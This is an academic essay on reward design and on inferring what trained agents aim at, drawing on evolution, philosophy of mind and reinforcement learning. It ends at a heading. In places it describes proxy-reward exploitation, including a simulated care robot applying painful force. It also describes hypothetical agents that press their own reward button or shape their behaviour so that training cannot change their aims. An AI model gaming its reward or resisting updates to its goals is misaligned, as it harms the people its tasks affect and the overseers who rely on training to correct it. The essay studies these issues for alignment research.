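The bird that was rewarded only for eating did much worse than a bird that moved at random. It planned well, but its model was wrong, so it got stuck waiting where there were no worms. The best reward left the model wrong but added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently, which kept it moving systematically from corridor to corridor. An action last taken ten steps ago earned about 0.89, six times the reward for a worm. Anyone inferring the designers' objective from this reward would conclude that they wanted the bird to explore and cared little about whether it ate.

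Planning too few steps ahead can also make the best internal reward differ from the designer's objective. The bird did not have this limit, because it planned until its estimates stopped changing. Suppose a robot considers only its next three moves and the nearest can is five squares away. If only cans earn reward, every plan it considers is worth 0, so it has no reason to prefer one. If each square closer to the can also earns a reward of 1, a plan that leads straight towards the can is worth 3, and the robot follows it.

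Over a complete episode, this potential-based reward would cancel out, but the robot plans only three moves ahead, so the total still includes the potential of the square where the plan ends. The reward can therefore determine what a short-sighted planner does, even though it makes no difference to an ideal one. It can also mislead the robot, which may stay pressed against a wall if getting round it means taking several steps away from the can.

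### Motivation that evolves together with the learner

The experiments so far kept the learner fixed and searched only for its reward, but in nature both evolve. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) simulated this by giving each agent two neural networks. Evolution set the starting weights of both, as *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) explains. The action network selected the agent's actions and kept learning during its life. The evaluation network stayed fixed during that time, and its ratings of the results guided the action network's learning. Each agent was therefore born with a reward function and some initial habits.

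Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that Ackley and Littman's evaluation network had a fairly easy task, because its inputs included the agent's health and energy. They made the task harder by giving agents only the number of the state, in binary. Their worlds had 16 states and four actions, and each state added −1, 0 or 1 to fitness. The state's number did not indicate whether the state was good for the agent, so the agent's evaluation network could be useful only if selection, over many generations, had made its output correlate with fitness.

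This worked well in one of the three worlds. After 200 generations, agents with fixed behaviour had an average fitness of 0.44 per step. Agents that could learn reached 0.58 when they met every state 100 times, and 0.63 when they met every state 500 times. These averages include the mistakes the agents made while learning. The correlation between the evolved evaluations and true fitness rose to about 0.7.

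Some of the remaining errors were useful. One agent's evaluation network rated three states highly even though they added nothing to fitness, including state 14. From state 12, two of the agent's actions lead to state 13, which is worth −1, and the other two lead to states 14 and 15, which are both worth 0. Because the network overrated state 14, the agent learned to go there and avoided state 13.

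An accurate evaluation would have worked less well with this agent's learning rule, which treats any evaluation above 0.5 as a success and anything else as a failure. If only states worth 1 counted as successes, all four actions in state 12 would be failures, and the agent would keep moving away from whatever it had just tried. If all neutral states counted as successes, the agent would not learn to prefer a good state to a neutral one elsewhere. Overrating a few well-placed neutral states is a reasonable compromise.

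Another type of agent predicted the state that each action would produce and then evaluated the predicted state. Over the generations, the predictions became slightly less accurate while the agents' fitness rose, even though the agents learned to predict directly from what happened. One agent predicted 1 as the first binary digit of every state, which reduced the 16 states to eight. In that world the two states in each merged pair had the same fitness, so the agent lost no important information and had less to learn. Batali and Grundy suggest that the distortion began early, when the evaluation networks were still poor and accurate predictions gave no advantage, and that selection then favoured pairs of networks whose errors worked well together.

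They tested only three small worlds, and in the other two learning did not reliably help. In the easiest world, agents with fixed behaviour scored 0.69, while those that learned from 100 encounters with each state scored 0.60. Evolving a reward function is worthwhile only if it is easier overall than evolving the behaviour directly.

### Why evolution might give animals a taste for food

Economists have similarly asked why people enjoy eating if evolution selects for descendants. People could instead want only descendants and eat as a means to have them. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue in *Information, evolution and utility* that this would require people to know too much, because they would have to judge how each meal affected their chances of having descendants.

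In their model, an animal can accept or reject an option, such as eating some food it has found. If it accepts, it succeeds in the evolutionary sense with probability p, and if it rejects, with probability q. It doesn't know p and q but receives a signal about each, and it has to interpret both signals by the same rule. Success has a utility of 1. The act of accepting has a utility of y, which stands for how much the animal enjoys eating. Let Δ be the true difference p − q and δ the animal's estimate of it. The animal accepts if y + δ is above 0, and the best y satisfies

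E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

In other words, the animal should be undecided exactly when the option is, on average, neither better nor worse than the alternative.

One of the paper's examples shows how a taste can partly make up for bad information. Suppose p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the animal observes it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the animal's signal about q is pure noise with the same distribution as p. The animal trusts both signals equally. When it estimates the difference as δ, the true difference is 1/6 + δ/2 on average. The best taste y makes this average zero when δ = −y, which gives y = 1/3, so the best animal enjoys eating for its own sake a third as much as it values success. It would succeed 50% of the time without this taste and about 52.5% with it. An animal that knew the true q would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the taste recovers almost half of the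 success lost to the bad signal.

The best taste for food depends on the mistakes an animal makes in close cases, not on how valuable food is on average. An animal that always judged a meal's value correctly would need no taste for food, however important food was. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution would adjust the animal's tastes rather than correct its beliefs because tastes are easier to change. A small mutation can make an animal like carrots a little more, and selection will keep the change if it helps, however complicated the reason. Building knowledge of vitamin A into a brain would be much harder.

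They also explain why the presence of food can make it hard to resist. An animal may be quite reliable when it judges that a hunt is too dangerous, but less so when it judges that food will remain plentiful, because a famine can come after many good years. The animal would benefit from acting on the first judgement and often ignoring the second. Evolution can achieve this by making an uneaten steak unpleasant to look at, which increases the pull of a steak at hand without making the animal more willing to hunt.

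Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, consider a different limit. They assume that the brain can produce only a limited range of happiness, and that people can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by too little. The best happiness function is then a step function, which gives minimum happiness for results below a threshold and maximum happiness for results above it.

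Suppose one route yields 10 pieces of fruit on average and another yields 9, with both yields normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. If happiness rises linearly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 pieces, the routes' expected happiness differs by only 0.01. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 at 9.5 pieces, the better route reaches that threshold about 60% of the time and the worse one about 40%, so the difference is 0.2. Somebody who notices only differences above 0.05 could tell which route is better in the second case but not in the first.

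If a good season raises the yields to 20 and 19, both routes almost always pass the old threshold and feel equally good. The threshold has to rise to distinguish them again, which is Rayo and Becker's explanation for why people get used to success. People also compare themselves with others, because other people's results are evidence of what is currently possible. Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* that people who foresaw such adjustments might choose differently, and that this could be why people overestimate how much satisfaction their choices will bring.

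These models show which tastes would be best under certain limits, but not that human tastes evolved for these reasons. Their assumption of a single rule for all signals is also deliberately crude. But they lead to the same conclusion as the simulations using a different method. The best internal reward makes up for what a particular learner gets wrong, so it can't be derived from the designer's objective alone.

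### The case for giving a perfect learner the true objective

One could object that all of these differences come from the learners' limits. A learner without those limits should be given the true objective, so the special rewards should become unnecessary as learners improve.

For an ideal learner, no reward works better than the designer's objective, F. Suppose the learner knows how likely each environment is, draws the right conclusions from everything it observes and can compare all possible ways of behaving. If its reward is F, it will choose the behaviour with the highest expected F, and no other reward could lead it to a better one. Samuelson and Swinkels reach the same result in their model, where an agent that fully understands the world does strictly better if it cares only about descendants.

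The condition is weaker than perfect understanding. The agent may misjudge options that are clearly good or clearly bad, as long as it is right on average when it thinks two options are equally good. But an imperfect agent would meet even this condition only by coincidence, and an agent that faces many kinds of decisions would have to meet it in each one.

Unlimited training is not enough to make a learner ideal. An agent's fitness is measured over its whole life, including the time it spends learning, so an agent that makes a thousand mistakes before behaving perfectly may score lower than one that makes ten and then settles for slightly worse behaviour. More time would not help the bird in the corridors either, because its model cannot represent the information it needs.

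The learner must also value the future as the designer does. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, fitness counted every meal equally, but the agents discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. To such an agent, two meals 100 steps from now are worth 2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.73, so it would prefer one meal now. It would make this choice however accurately it predicted the consequences, but a different reward could correct it.

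A further difficulty arises when many agents learn at the same time. Each changes the environment of the others, so the behaviour that earns the most fitness keeps changing. Abrantes and colleagues point out that the best reward then changes too, so evolution has no fixed reward to settle on. They also consider the two loops very computationally demanding to simulate. In place of the loops, they used a single reward, calculated by the simulator, for the survival and reproduction of an agent's genes, and trained agents on it directly. In two simple environments, these agents survived and reproduced better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. This supports the objection to some extent, since a reward close to the true objective can work well in practice. But they did not compare this reward with one from an outer search, and they do not claim that it is the best possible reward.

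The objection is therefore more useful for predicting what ideal learners would do than for designing real ones. It also depends on the designer being able to write down the true objective. If F is only a proxy for that objective, a better learner will be better at exploiting F's errors.

### Letting a language model write the reward

Engineers have long run the outer loop by hand. They write a reward, train a system, watch what it does and change the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, traces the automated version of this work back to the optimal reward problem and uses nearly the same formula. The paper also describes Eureka, a 2024 system in which a language model writes reward functions as short programs.

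In one run, the task was to make a simulated robot arm press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, and Eureka trained a separate policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the best reward and showed the language model how its terms, such as those for reaching and pressing, changed during training. The language model used this to revise the reward. Such systems typically produce much better rewards than people do, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. Later rounds help less and less, probably because they mostly adjust the weights of existing terms.

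A reward chosen in this way may suit only the learner used to choose it. Booth and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that designers can overfit a reward to one learner. The risk arises because each history h in the formula for the optimal reward depends on the learner as well as on the reward. For example, a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked would not need the bonus that helped the forgetful bird, and might waste time collecting it. If designers change their learning algorithm or train for much longer, the old reward may therefore no longer be a good one.

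The other risk comes from the score that the outer loop uses. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six existing methods and two new ones on four sets of simulated robot tasks. Each task had a hand-written *reference reward*, which the language model did not see. Two authors then watched recordings and rated whether the robots had completed the task and whether they had done so naturally.

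The difference was largest for simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some robots that were supposed to walk or crawl flailed wildly. To check whether the training was at fault, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much, so a policy could score well on the reference reward without walking.

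An unnatural gait might be acceptable if the designer only wanted the robot to move, but hurting a patient would not be. A simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch did well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. In both cases, the outer search worked as intended and found rewards that led to high scores, but the scores left out something the designers cared about.

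The study was small, with only two raters, who were also authors, but they gave the humanoids the lowest possible mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings. Adding naturalness to the score would be harder for other tasks, since across all tasks the correlation between the two raters' marks was 0.83 for task completion but only 0.54 for naturalness.

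## What was selected for and why good performance does not settle it

Singh and colleagues chose their forgetful bird's reward by how many worms it led the bird to eat. The planner, however, was mostly maximising a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently. Somebody who knew only how the reward was chosen and how well the bird ate would probably conclude, wrongly, that it was trying to eat as many worms as possible.

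The mistaken conclusion comes from an argument that is easy to make without noticing. If F is the score that the training process uses, it goes like this:

1. The process favoured mechanisms that scored highly on F.
2. This mechanism scores highly on F.
3. Therefore, this mechanism is optimising F.

Both premises are true of the bird. If the conclusion means only that the mechanism's behaviour produces a high F, it repeats the second premise. People usually mean that the mechanism steers towards F, which does not follow, because neither premise describes how the mechanism works. The argument needs a further premise, that only a mechanism steering towards F could have scored so well in training. Robby's table is a counterexample to that premise if it steers towards nothing. The maze agent is another, because it looks for red things and scored well only because every door in its training was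 red. An agent could also score well on F as a means to something else, like the one that goes to corner A until training can no longer change it.

Good scores are evidence because they rule out mechanisms that would have done badly, but they can't distinguish between mechanisms that would have done equally well. Suppose we initially think a maze agent is three times as likely to be looking for red things as for doors. Either agent would solve every training maze, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 however many perfect runs we see. We would learn more from a single maze with a blue door.

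### Selection of a property and selection for it

The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated part of the problem with a child's toy in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. A good shake sends the smallest balls to the bottom. Suppose that only the smallest balls are green, and that all of them are. Every ball at the bottom is then both small and green, but it got there only because of its size.

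Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, uses causation to distinguish selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait if individuals with the trait are fitter on average than those without it, and selection for a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. The toy produces selection of small balls and of green balls, but selection only for being small. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, tells the two apart by changing one property of a ball while leaving the toy and the shaking as they are. A small ball painted blue would still reach the bottom, and a large ball painted green would not.

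Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that natural selection can draw this distinction. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. If the two always occur together, they argued, there cannot be selection for pumping without selection for thumping, because nature has no mind to tell them apart. Sober (2010) replies in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that no mind is necessary. Pumping helps an animal survive and thumping does not, whether or not anyone notices. Biologists can find out which trait matters by muffling the sound, or by stopping the pumping and leaving the sound. Geneticists do something similar when they switch off one of two genes that always occur together, then the other, then both.

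Selection for a trait can also leave no visible result. In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Jeler discusses a case of Sober's in which type A resists predators better and type B resists disease better. Suppose there are 100 of each. Disease kills 30 of type A and 10 of type B, while predators kill 10 of type A and 30 of type B. Each type has 60 survivors, so their shares of the population have not changed, even though there was selection for both kinds of resistance.

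In 2004, Candolin studied how males of a water insect, *Sigara falleni*, compete for mates. A large body helped them, while large claw-like segments on the front legs were a handicap. Larger males tended to have larger segments, so the two effects cancelled out and there was no net selection on segment size. Similarly, a reward for thorough answers and a penalty for long ones could leave the length of a language model's answers unchanged, even though both affected its training.

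Sober's distinction does not solve the whole problem, because a mechanism need not aim at what the process selected for. In the red-door mazes, we know that the agent earned its reward by reaching a door. But a part of the network that responds to red would also have caused the agent to reach doors, so by Sober's definition there was selection for having such a part. A part that responds to the shape of a door would have worked just as well.

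### What the frog is snapping at

Philosophers of mind illustrate this difficulty with a frog. A leopard frog snaps at any small, dark thing that moves past at the right distance and speed. It cannot tell a fly from a pellet, but where frogs evolved, enough of these things were flies for snapping at them to provide food. Some state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap. If that state means "fly", a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake, but if it means "small, dark, moving thing", the frog has not.

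The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories that try to settle such questions by looking at biological functions. These theories hold that what a state is about depends on the function of the parts that produce or use it, and that this function usually depends on past selection, but their supporters disagree about the frog.

Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He saw a problem with this in certain ocean bacteria, whose tiny internal magnets steer them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north, and their evolutionary history fits both descriptions.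 Dretske suggested in 1986 that a state has a definite content only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because then no fixed list of signals could be what the state represents instead. He later dropped this general requirement, which seemed to imply that inborn senses could never misrepresent anything. It still has some merit as a practical test, since a frog that also learned to find flies by sound and smell would more plausibly be seeking flies themselves.

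Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the state, which is the frog's prey-catching system. In the past, this system helped frogs survive only when the tongue landed on food, so she concludes that the state means "frog food". Critics object that the tongue also helped only when the fly carried no disease and no crow was nearby, so the state should mean "healthy food with no crow about". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan replies that the visual system would need to pick up signs of disease and crows for the state to mean this, and that no such signs reach it.

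Karen Neander works out what the state means by looking at the part that produces it. Selection can only favour abilities that some ancestor had, and no frog's eye has ever responded to nutritional value. It responds to small, dark, moving things, so Neander holds that this is what the state means. The frog can still make mistakes on this view, as when frogs with certain brain damage attack an experimenter's hand or their own legs.

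Fodor thought the whole approach must fail. If all the flies in the frog's world are small, dark, moving things, and all such things are flies, then snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other, so selection would give no reason to prefer either description. The standard reply uses Sober's distinction, since two properties can always occur together even when only one of them causes the benefit.

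Artiga shows why this reply doesn't settle the matter. Changing a ball's colour doesn't change the toy's result, but changing either what the frog's prey looked like or whether it was food would have made a difference. If small dark things had not been food, frogs would have starved or evolved a different detector, and the same would have happened if flies had not looked like small dark things. Sober's distinction separates causes from properties that merely accompany them, but here both properties are causes, because the frog got fed by detecting small dark things. Goode and Griffiths accept all the descriptions and assign them to different sciences, with "dark spot" for neuroanatomy and "fly" for ecology. Artiga objects that what the frog represents would then depend on what an observer wanted to explain.

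Another example, by Paul Pietroski, shows more clearly why the answer matters. The kimu are imaginary creatures, all colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red. Those kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to watch the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that seeing red produces in the kimu means that there are no snorf in that direction, and she accepts this result. As a test, Pietroski imagines somebody planting a red flag in a crowd of snorf. The kimu that see red will eagerly walk up to it.

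Neander's kind of answer is more useful for predicting what a mechanism will do somewhere new, because it describes what the mechanism responds to. It correctly predicts that the kimu will walk up to the flag. Millikan's kind of answer explains why the mechanism exists and what counts as a failure. For an agent that learned to approach red things, her approach would suggest that its internal state means "door", since only doors led to reward. This would be a good reason to call the agent's behaviour in a maze with blue doors a malfunction, but it would not help anyone predict that behaviour.

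### Being optimised and being an optimiser

Knowing what a system's state is about does not show whether the system compares plans or merely reacts. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this depends on what happens inside the system and cannot be inferred from its behaviour. Like the bottle cap in their example, a neural network that labels photographs is usually not an optimiser. It makes few errors because gradient descent searched for good weights, but the network itself does not search when it labels a picture.

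Some networks, such as TreeQN, search through possible future states because their designers built that search into their calculations. Hubinger and colleagues think that a sufficiently flexible network could learn to do this without being designed to. There would then be two optimisers, the training procedure and the network, each with its own criterion, and the programmers would have written only the training procedure's.

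They single out internal search because a system that searches should keep pursuing its own criterion when circumstances change. This is plausible, but they admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. The definition therefore covers one important kind of learned aim, but not everything that might guide a system's behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy for the two criteria. Plants carry out responses that selection fixed in advance. Humans also plan, but few plan to spread their genes, and some use their planning ability to avoid having children. Hubinger and colleagues call the analogy evocative but do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

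The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had made the biological point earlier, in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), which describes organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. A taste for sugar, for example, led people to ripe fruit when sugar was scarce. People who now live near a supermarket still have the taste, and it can make them ill. If they were pursuing fitness, they would lose interest in sugar as soon as they learned that it was bad for them, and they would use contraception much less.

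Tooby and Cosmides concluded from this that counting people's children today reveals little about how their minds work, so psychologists should study the mind's mechanisms and the conditions that shaped them. An engineer could make the same argument for studying a trained network's mechanisms and its training environment.

A creature that executes adaptations can also have aims. One human adaptation is the ability to make plans, and a person who plans for years to become rich is executing it. The claim that people's aims are not fitness rests on evidence about people, not on the fact that selection produced them. Selection could in principle produce a creature that did pursue fitness, if some of its ancestors had been able to represent fitness and had gained from pursuing it.

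### Many rewards for one policy

Reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of the frog problem, in which we ask which reward function a policy is best for rather than what a state means. A policy is almost always best for more than one reward function.

Suppose a robot lives in two rooms, left and right, and can either stay where it is or move to the other room at each step. We see it move from left to right and then stay there. The discount on later rewards is 0.9. Each of the following reward functions makes this policy optimal:

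| Left: stay | Left: move | Right: stay | Right: move | What the robot might seem to want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | To be in the right-hand room |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | To avoid the left-hand room |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | To cross from left to right without going back |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Under the first reward, staying in the right-hand room forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Moving there from the left is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the robot waits on the left for one step before moving, it gets 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 1 less than if it moves immediately. Under the second reward, moving is worth 0 and waiting is worth −1. Under the third, moving is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9. Under the last, all policies are equally good, including the one we saw.

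The first three descriptions stop being equivalent if somebody builds a third room. A robot that wants to be on the right would ignore it. One that only wants to avoid the left would have no preference between the other two rooms. One that likes crossing from left to right might use the new room to get back to the left and cross again.

The robot's mistakes can help rule out some of these rewards, but they can't distinguish the first three. Suppose the robot is slightly random and makes mistakes less often when they lose more value. In a common model of this, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the action's value. The all-zero reward is then easy to rule out, because it would make the robot choose at random. If every number in the first row were doubled, waiting would be worse than the better choice by 2 instead of 1, and the robot would make the better choice 88%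 of the time instead of 73%. We could tell this apart from the original reward only if we knew how random the robot was. The first three rewards, however, give the same percentage. Under each of them, waiting on the left is worse than the better choice by exactly 1, and so is leaving the right-hand room, because the three differ only by potential-based shaping.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains for many kinds of evidence. Two kinds of change to the reward have no effect on the behaviour of a learner that makes mistakes in this way: shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose that pressing a button opens a red door half the time and a blue door half the time. A reward of 10 for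 red and 0 for blue averages 5 per press, and so does 0 for red and 10 for blue. Both rewards lead to the same behaviour until somebody rewires the button to always open the blue door. A press is then worth 0 under the first reward and 10 under the second.

The ambiguity is therefore harmless if someone uses the inferred reward only in the environment where they observed the behaviour. It can be very serious in an environment that works differently, which is usually where people want to know what a system optimises.

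Enough information about a robot's preferences would determine its reward almost completely. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from a full set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between them. If the preferences satisfy five axioms, they correspond to a reward function that is unique except for its scale. Such preferences distinguish even the first and third rows of the table. A robot with the first reward would rather spend one more step in the right-hand room than have everything end now, while a robot with the third would have no preference. But if a robot never gets to choose when things end, we can't tell from its behaviour which of these two rewards it has.

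Some goals do not correspond to any reward function. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a limit. Suppose a day of foraging brings 10 units of food and a 4% risk of death, a day in the burrow brings neither, and the animal can accept an average risk of 2%. Its best plan is to forage on a randomly chosen half of all days, which brings an average of 5 units a day. If the animal were maximising an average reward, this plan could be optimal only if foraging and hiding were equally good, and then foraging every day, at twice the acceptable risk, would be just as good. Hamidi and Deacon think that biological drives often work as limits to stay within. If so, asking which reward an evolved system maximises may be the wrong question, however well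 the system performs.

### Goals and competence

So far, we have assumed that the robot is either perfectly rational or imperfect in a way we know. In practice we know neither its goal nor its flaws, which makes the problem much worse, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*.

They divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, meaning any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. We observe only the policy. The robot that goes to the right-hand room could have a rational planner and a reward for being on the right. It could have a planner that always picks the worst possible action and a reward for being on the left. Or its planner could send it right whatever the reward function is. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

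Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work, because absurd explanations can be about as simple as the simplest one possible. For example, adding two minus signs turns a rational planner that likes the right into an anti-rational one that likes the left. A realistic account of a person, with particular desires and weaknesses, would probably be more complicated than the absurd ones. They conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot come from the behaviour.

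Knowing how the robot was trained would not help much here either. All three robots take the same actions and so earn the same score, which means a training process that responds only to the score cannot favour one over another. Looking inside the robot might help more. If we found that it compared several plans and took the one it rated highest, we would have good grounds for rejecting the planner that ignores rewards. Even then, we would be relying on the very reasonable assumption that the rating stands for what the robot wants.

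### The case for judging by behaviour alone

All of this assumes that there is a further fact about what a system is aiming at, which its behaviour may not reveal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett challenges this assumption in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in great detail, the system really has those beliefs and desires, however it works inside.

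There is a strong case for applying this view to training. Suppose a system's behaviour would track F under every relevant change. For example, we hide the doors, paint them blue, block the usual routes and scatter red objects about, and the system still gets to a door. We offer it easier ways to obtain everything that used to go along with doors, and it still prefers doors. It would be strange to doubt that doors are its goal. We never require more evidence than this to attribute goals to other people, and we do so without examining their brains.

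Flexible behaviour like this is good evidence of the internal structure that Dennett's opponents ask for. A mechanism could in principle produce it without aiming at anything, by looking up stored answers, but the table can easily be too large to store. Consider a program that guides drivers through a town with 50 junctions and 80 stretches of road, any of which might be closed. There are 50 × 49 = 2,450 pairs of start and destination and 2⁸⁰ combinations of closures, so a complete table would need about 3 × 10²⁷ entries, more than any computer could store. A program that finds a way through whichever roads we close must be working out routes somehow, though not necessarily by comparing plans. The two sides will therefore rarely disagree about a real system.

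Dennett also thinks that the frog's state can be indeterminate, and that this isn't a problem. He compares it to a drinks machine that accepts American quarters and is moved to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight works equally well. At first we would say the machine makes a mistake when it accepts the Panamanian coin, but after it has spent years there as a Panamanian machine, we would not. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and no hidden fact determines when the answer switches.

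High training scores still don't establish what an agent is after, because "every relevant change" includes situations that never came up in training, and training scores don't measure behaviour in those. Dennett could agree that an agent with a perfect record in red-door mazes might be after doors or red things. He would add that if no possible test could separate the two, there would be no further question about which one it was after.

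A drawback of this view is that nobody can test every relevant change, and we often want to know a system's aim before the change that matters has happened. In the meantime, someone who thinks aims are internal has a reason to look for them inside the system, while a follower of Dennett can look inside only to improve predictions of behaviour.

Bowling and colleagues raise another worry about defining goals by behaviour. If a goal is just a way of behaving, a system needs no intelligence to achieve it beyond what it takes to carry out that behaviour. But we normally think of a goal as something a system has to work out how to reach. Dennett can answer that the goal is whatever stays the same while the behaviour changes to suit the circumstances. That is a good answer for the route-finding program but a much weaker one for Robby, whose circumstances hardly change.

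The different views would look for different evidence that a maze agent is aiming at doors:

| View | Evidence that doors are the aim |
|---|---|
| Dennett | The agent gets to doors of any colour, by new routes and past other red objects |
| Hubinger and colleagues | An internal search rates possible plans by whether they reach a door |
| Millikan | In training, the agent's internal state led to reward only when there was a door |
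| Neander | Training favoured a part of the network that responds to doors themselves, and not just to red |

Behaviour in new mazes is relevant on nearly all of these views, at least as evidence. The exception is Millikan's, on which the answer would be the same however the agent behaved later. Donald Davidson's old thought experiment about Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself created by accident, illustrates this. Theories based on selection imply that Swampman has no thoughts about anything because he has no history, even though Davidson's friends could not tell the two apart. Some supporters accept this, and compare it to the discovery that a liquid that looks and tastes like water is not water if its chemistry is different.

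Swampman has a counterpart in machine learning that is easy to build. In the policy with two actions, rewarding one action produced exactly the same parameters as penalising the other. Two policies trained in these two ways have different histories but will behave identically in every situation. Their histories help us predict what they will do only as evidence of what their parameters are.

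## Arguments over whether trained systems come to pursue reward

Good performance does not show what a system is aiming at, but training may still make some aims more likely than others. Reward is an obvious candidate, because updates strengthen whatever led to more of it. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which deals with policy-gradient methods, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against expecting trained systems to pursue reward.

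Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. A robot that would rather press its own reward button than tidy a room for no reward fits this definition, even if nothing inside it represents reward.

He later divided the essay's case into three claims: that reward is not by definition a system's goal, that reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings, and that trained systems will not mainly pursue the reward signal. One can accept the first two and still reject the third, which is a prediction.

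### What the word "reward" suggests

The *reward hypothesis*, which Bowling and colleagues set out to settle, holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of some reward. This is a claim about which goals a reward can express, and we cannot infer from it which goal a network will have after training on one. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as maximising reward, which makes it sound as if anything trained this way must want reward, and the hypothesis can add to this impression.

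In the policy-gradient update, reward is only a multiplier on the gradient. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", a name that makes it much less obvious that a robot would want as much of it as possible. Some critics replied that the point was not new, because Hubinger and colleagues had already distinguished what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for.

Turner also objects to reading a reward function as a list of what things are worth. On that reading, Robby's 10 points for a can and −5 for a wall mean that one can makes up for two crashes. Turner sees such numbers as a reinforcement schedule, more like the way an animal trainer times food. Shaping rewards fit this view well, because a designer who rewards a soccer robot for approaching the ball does not care about the approach itself. The bonus that kept the forgetful bird moving fits it too.

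He concludes that designers should stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and instead ask what each reward will strengthen. That goes a little far, because the highest-scoring policies still matter. Training tends to move towards them even if it never reaches them, and a bad proxy can do damage along the way.

### Why Turner doubts that systems will pursue the signal

Turner's main argument for the prediction is that an update can strengthen only the computations a network is running at the time. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it drops rubbish into a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing the rubbish, the bin and the position of its arm, so the update strengthens those computations. If the network has no computations about reward, the update has none to strengthen. Similarly, the room may have blue walls, but we would not expect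 the robot to start tidying for the sake of blue walls.

The robot might later learn that the button causes updates. It could then predict that if it pressed the button, it would press it more often in future. Turner asks why a robot that cares about tidying would want that, since it would then tidy less.

He gives a similar example with fruit. An agent has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry, and now it faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If it understands its own training, it can foresee that eating the blueberry would turn it into an agent that looks for blueberries. It therefore stays out of the maze. Policy-gradient methods learn only from what the agent does, so the reward of 100 never affects it.

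Critics pointed out that an agent able to foresee the update could also foresee the reward, and that a planner that chooses by predicted reward would fetch the blueberry. The example works only if the agent chooses based on its existing aims rather than predicted reward, which is the point in dispute.

Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will find the best policy, typically provided it keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner argues that if such a guarantee applied to people, they would become drug addicts, because the learning process would eventually lead them to an intensely rewarding drug. Real learners do not explore this exhaustively, and a robot that kept trying every action would soon wreck itself.

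Turner also rejects the inference from selection for reward to pursuit of reward, noting that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without making it their aim. Evidence from humans supports him only in part, since he suspects that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. He expects trained systems to care about reward too, but as a weaker, secondary motive. Critics add that human brains contain much besides reinforcement learning, so people are a poor guide to what reinforcement learning produces.

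### Language models already know what reward is

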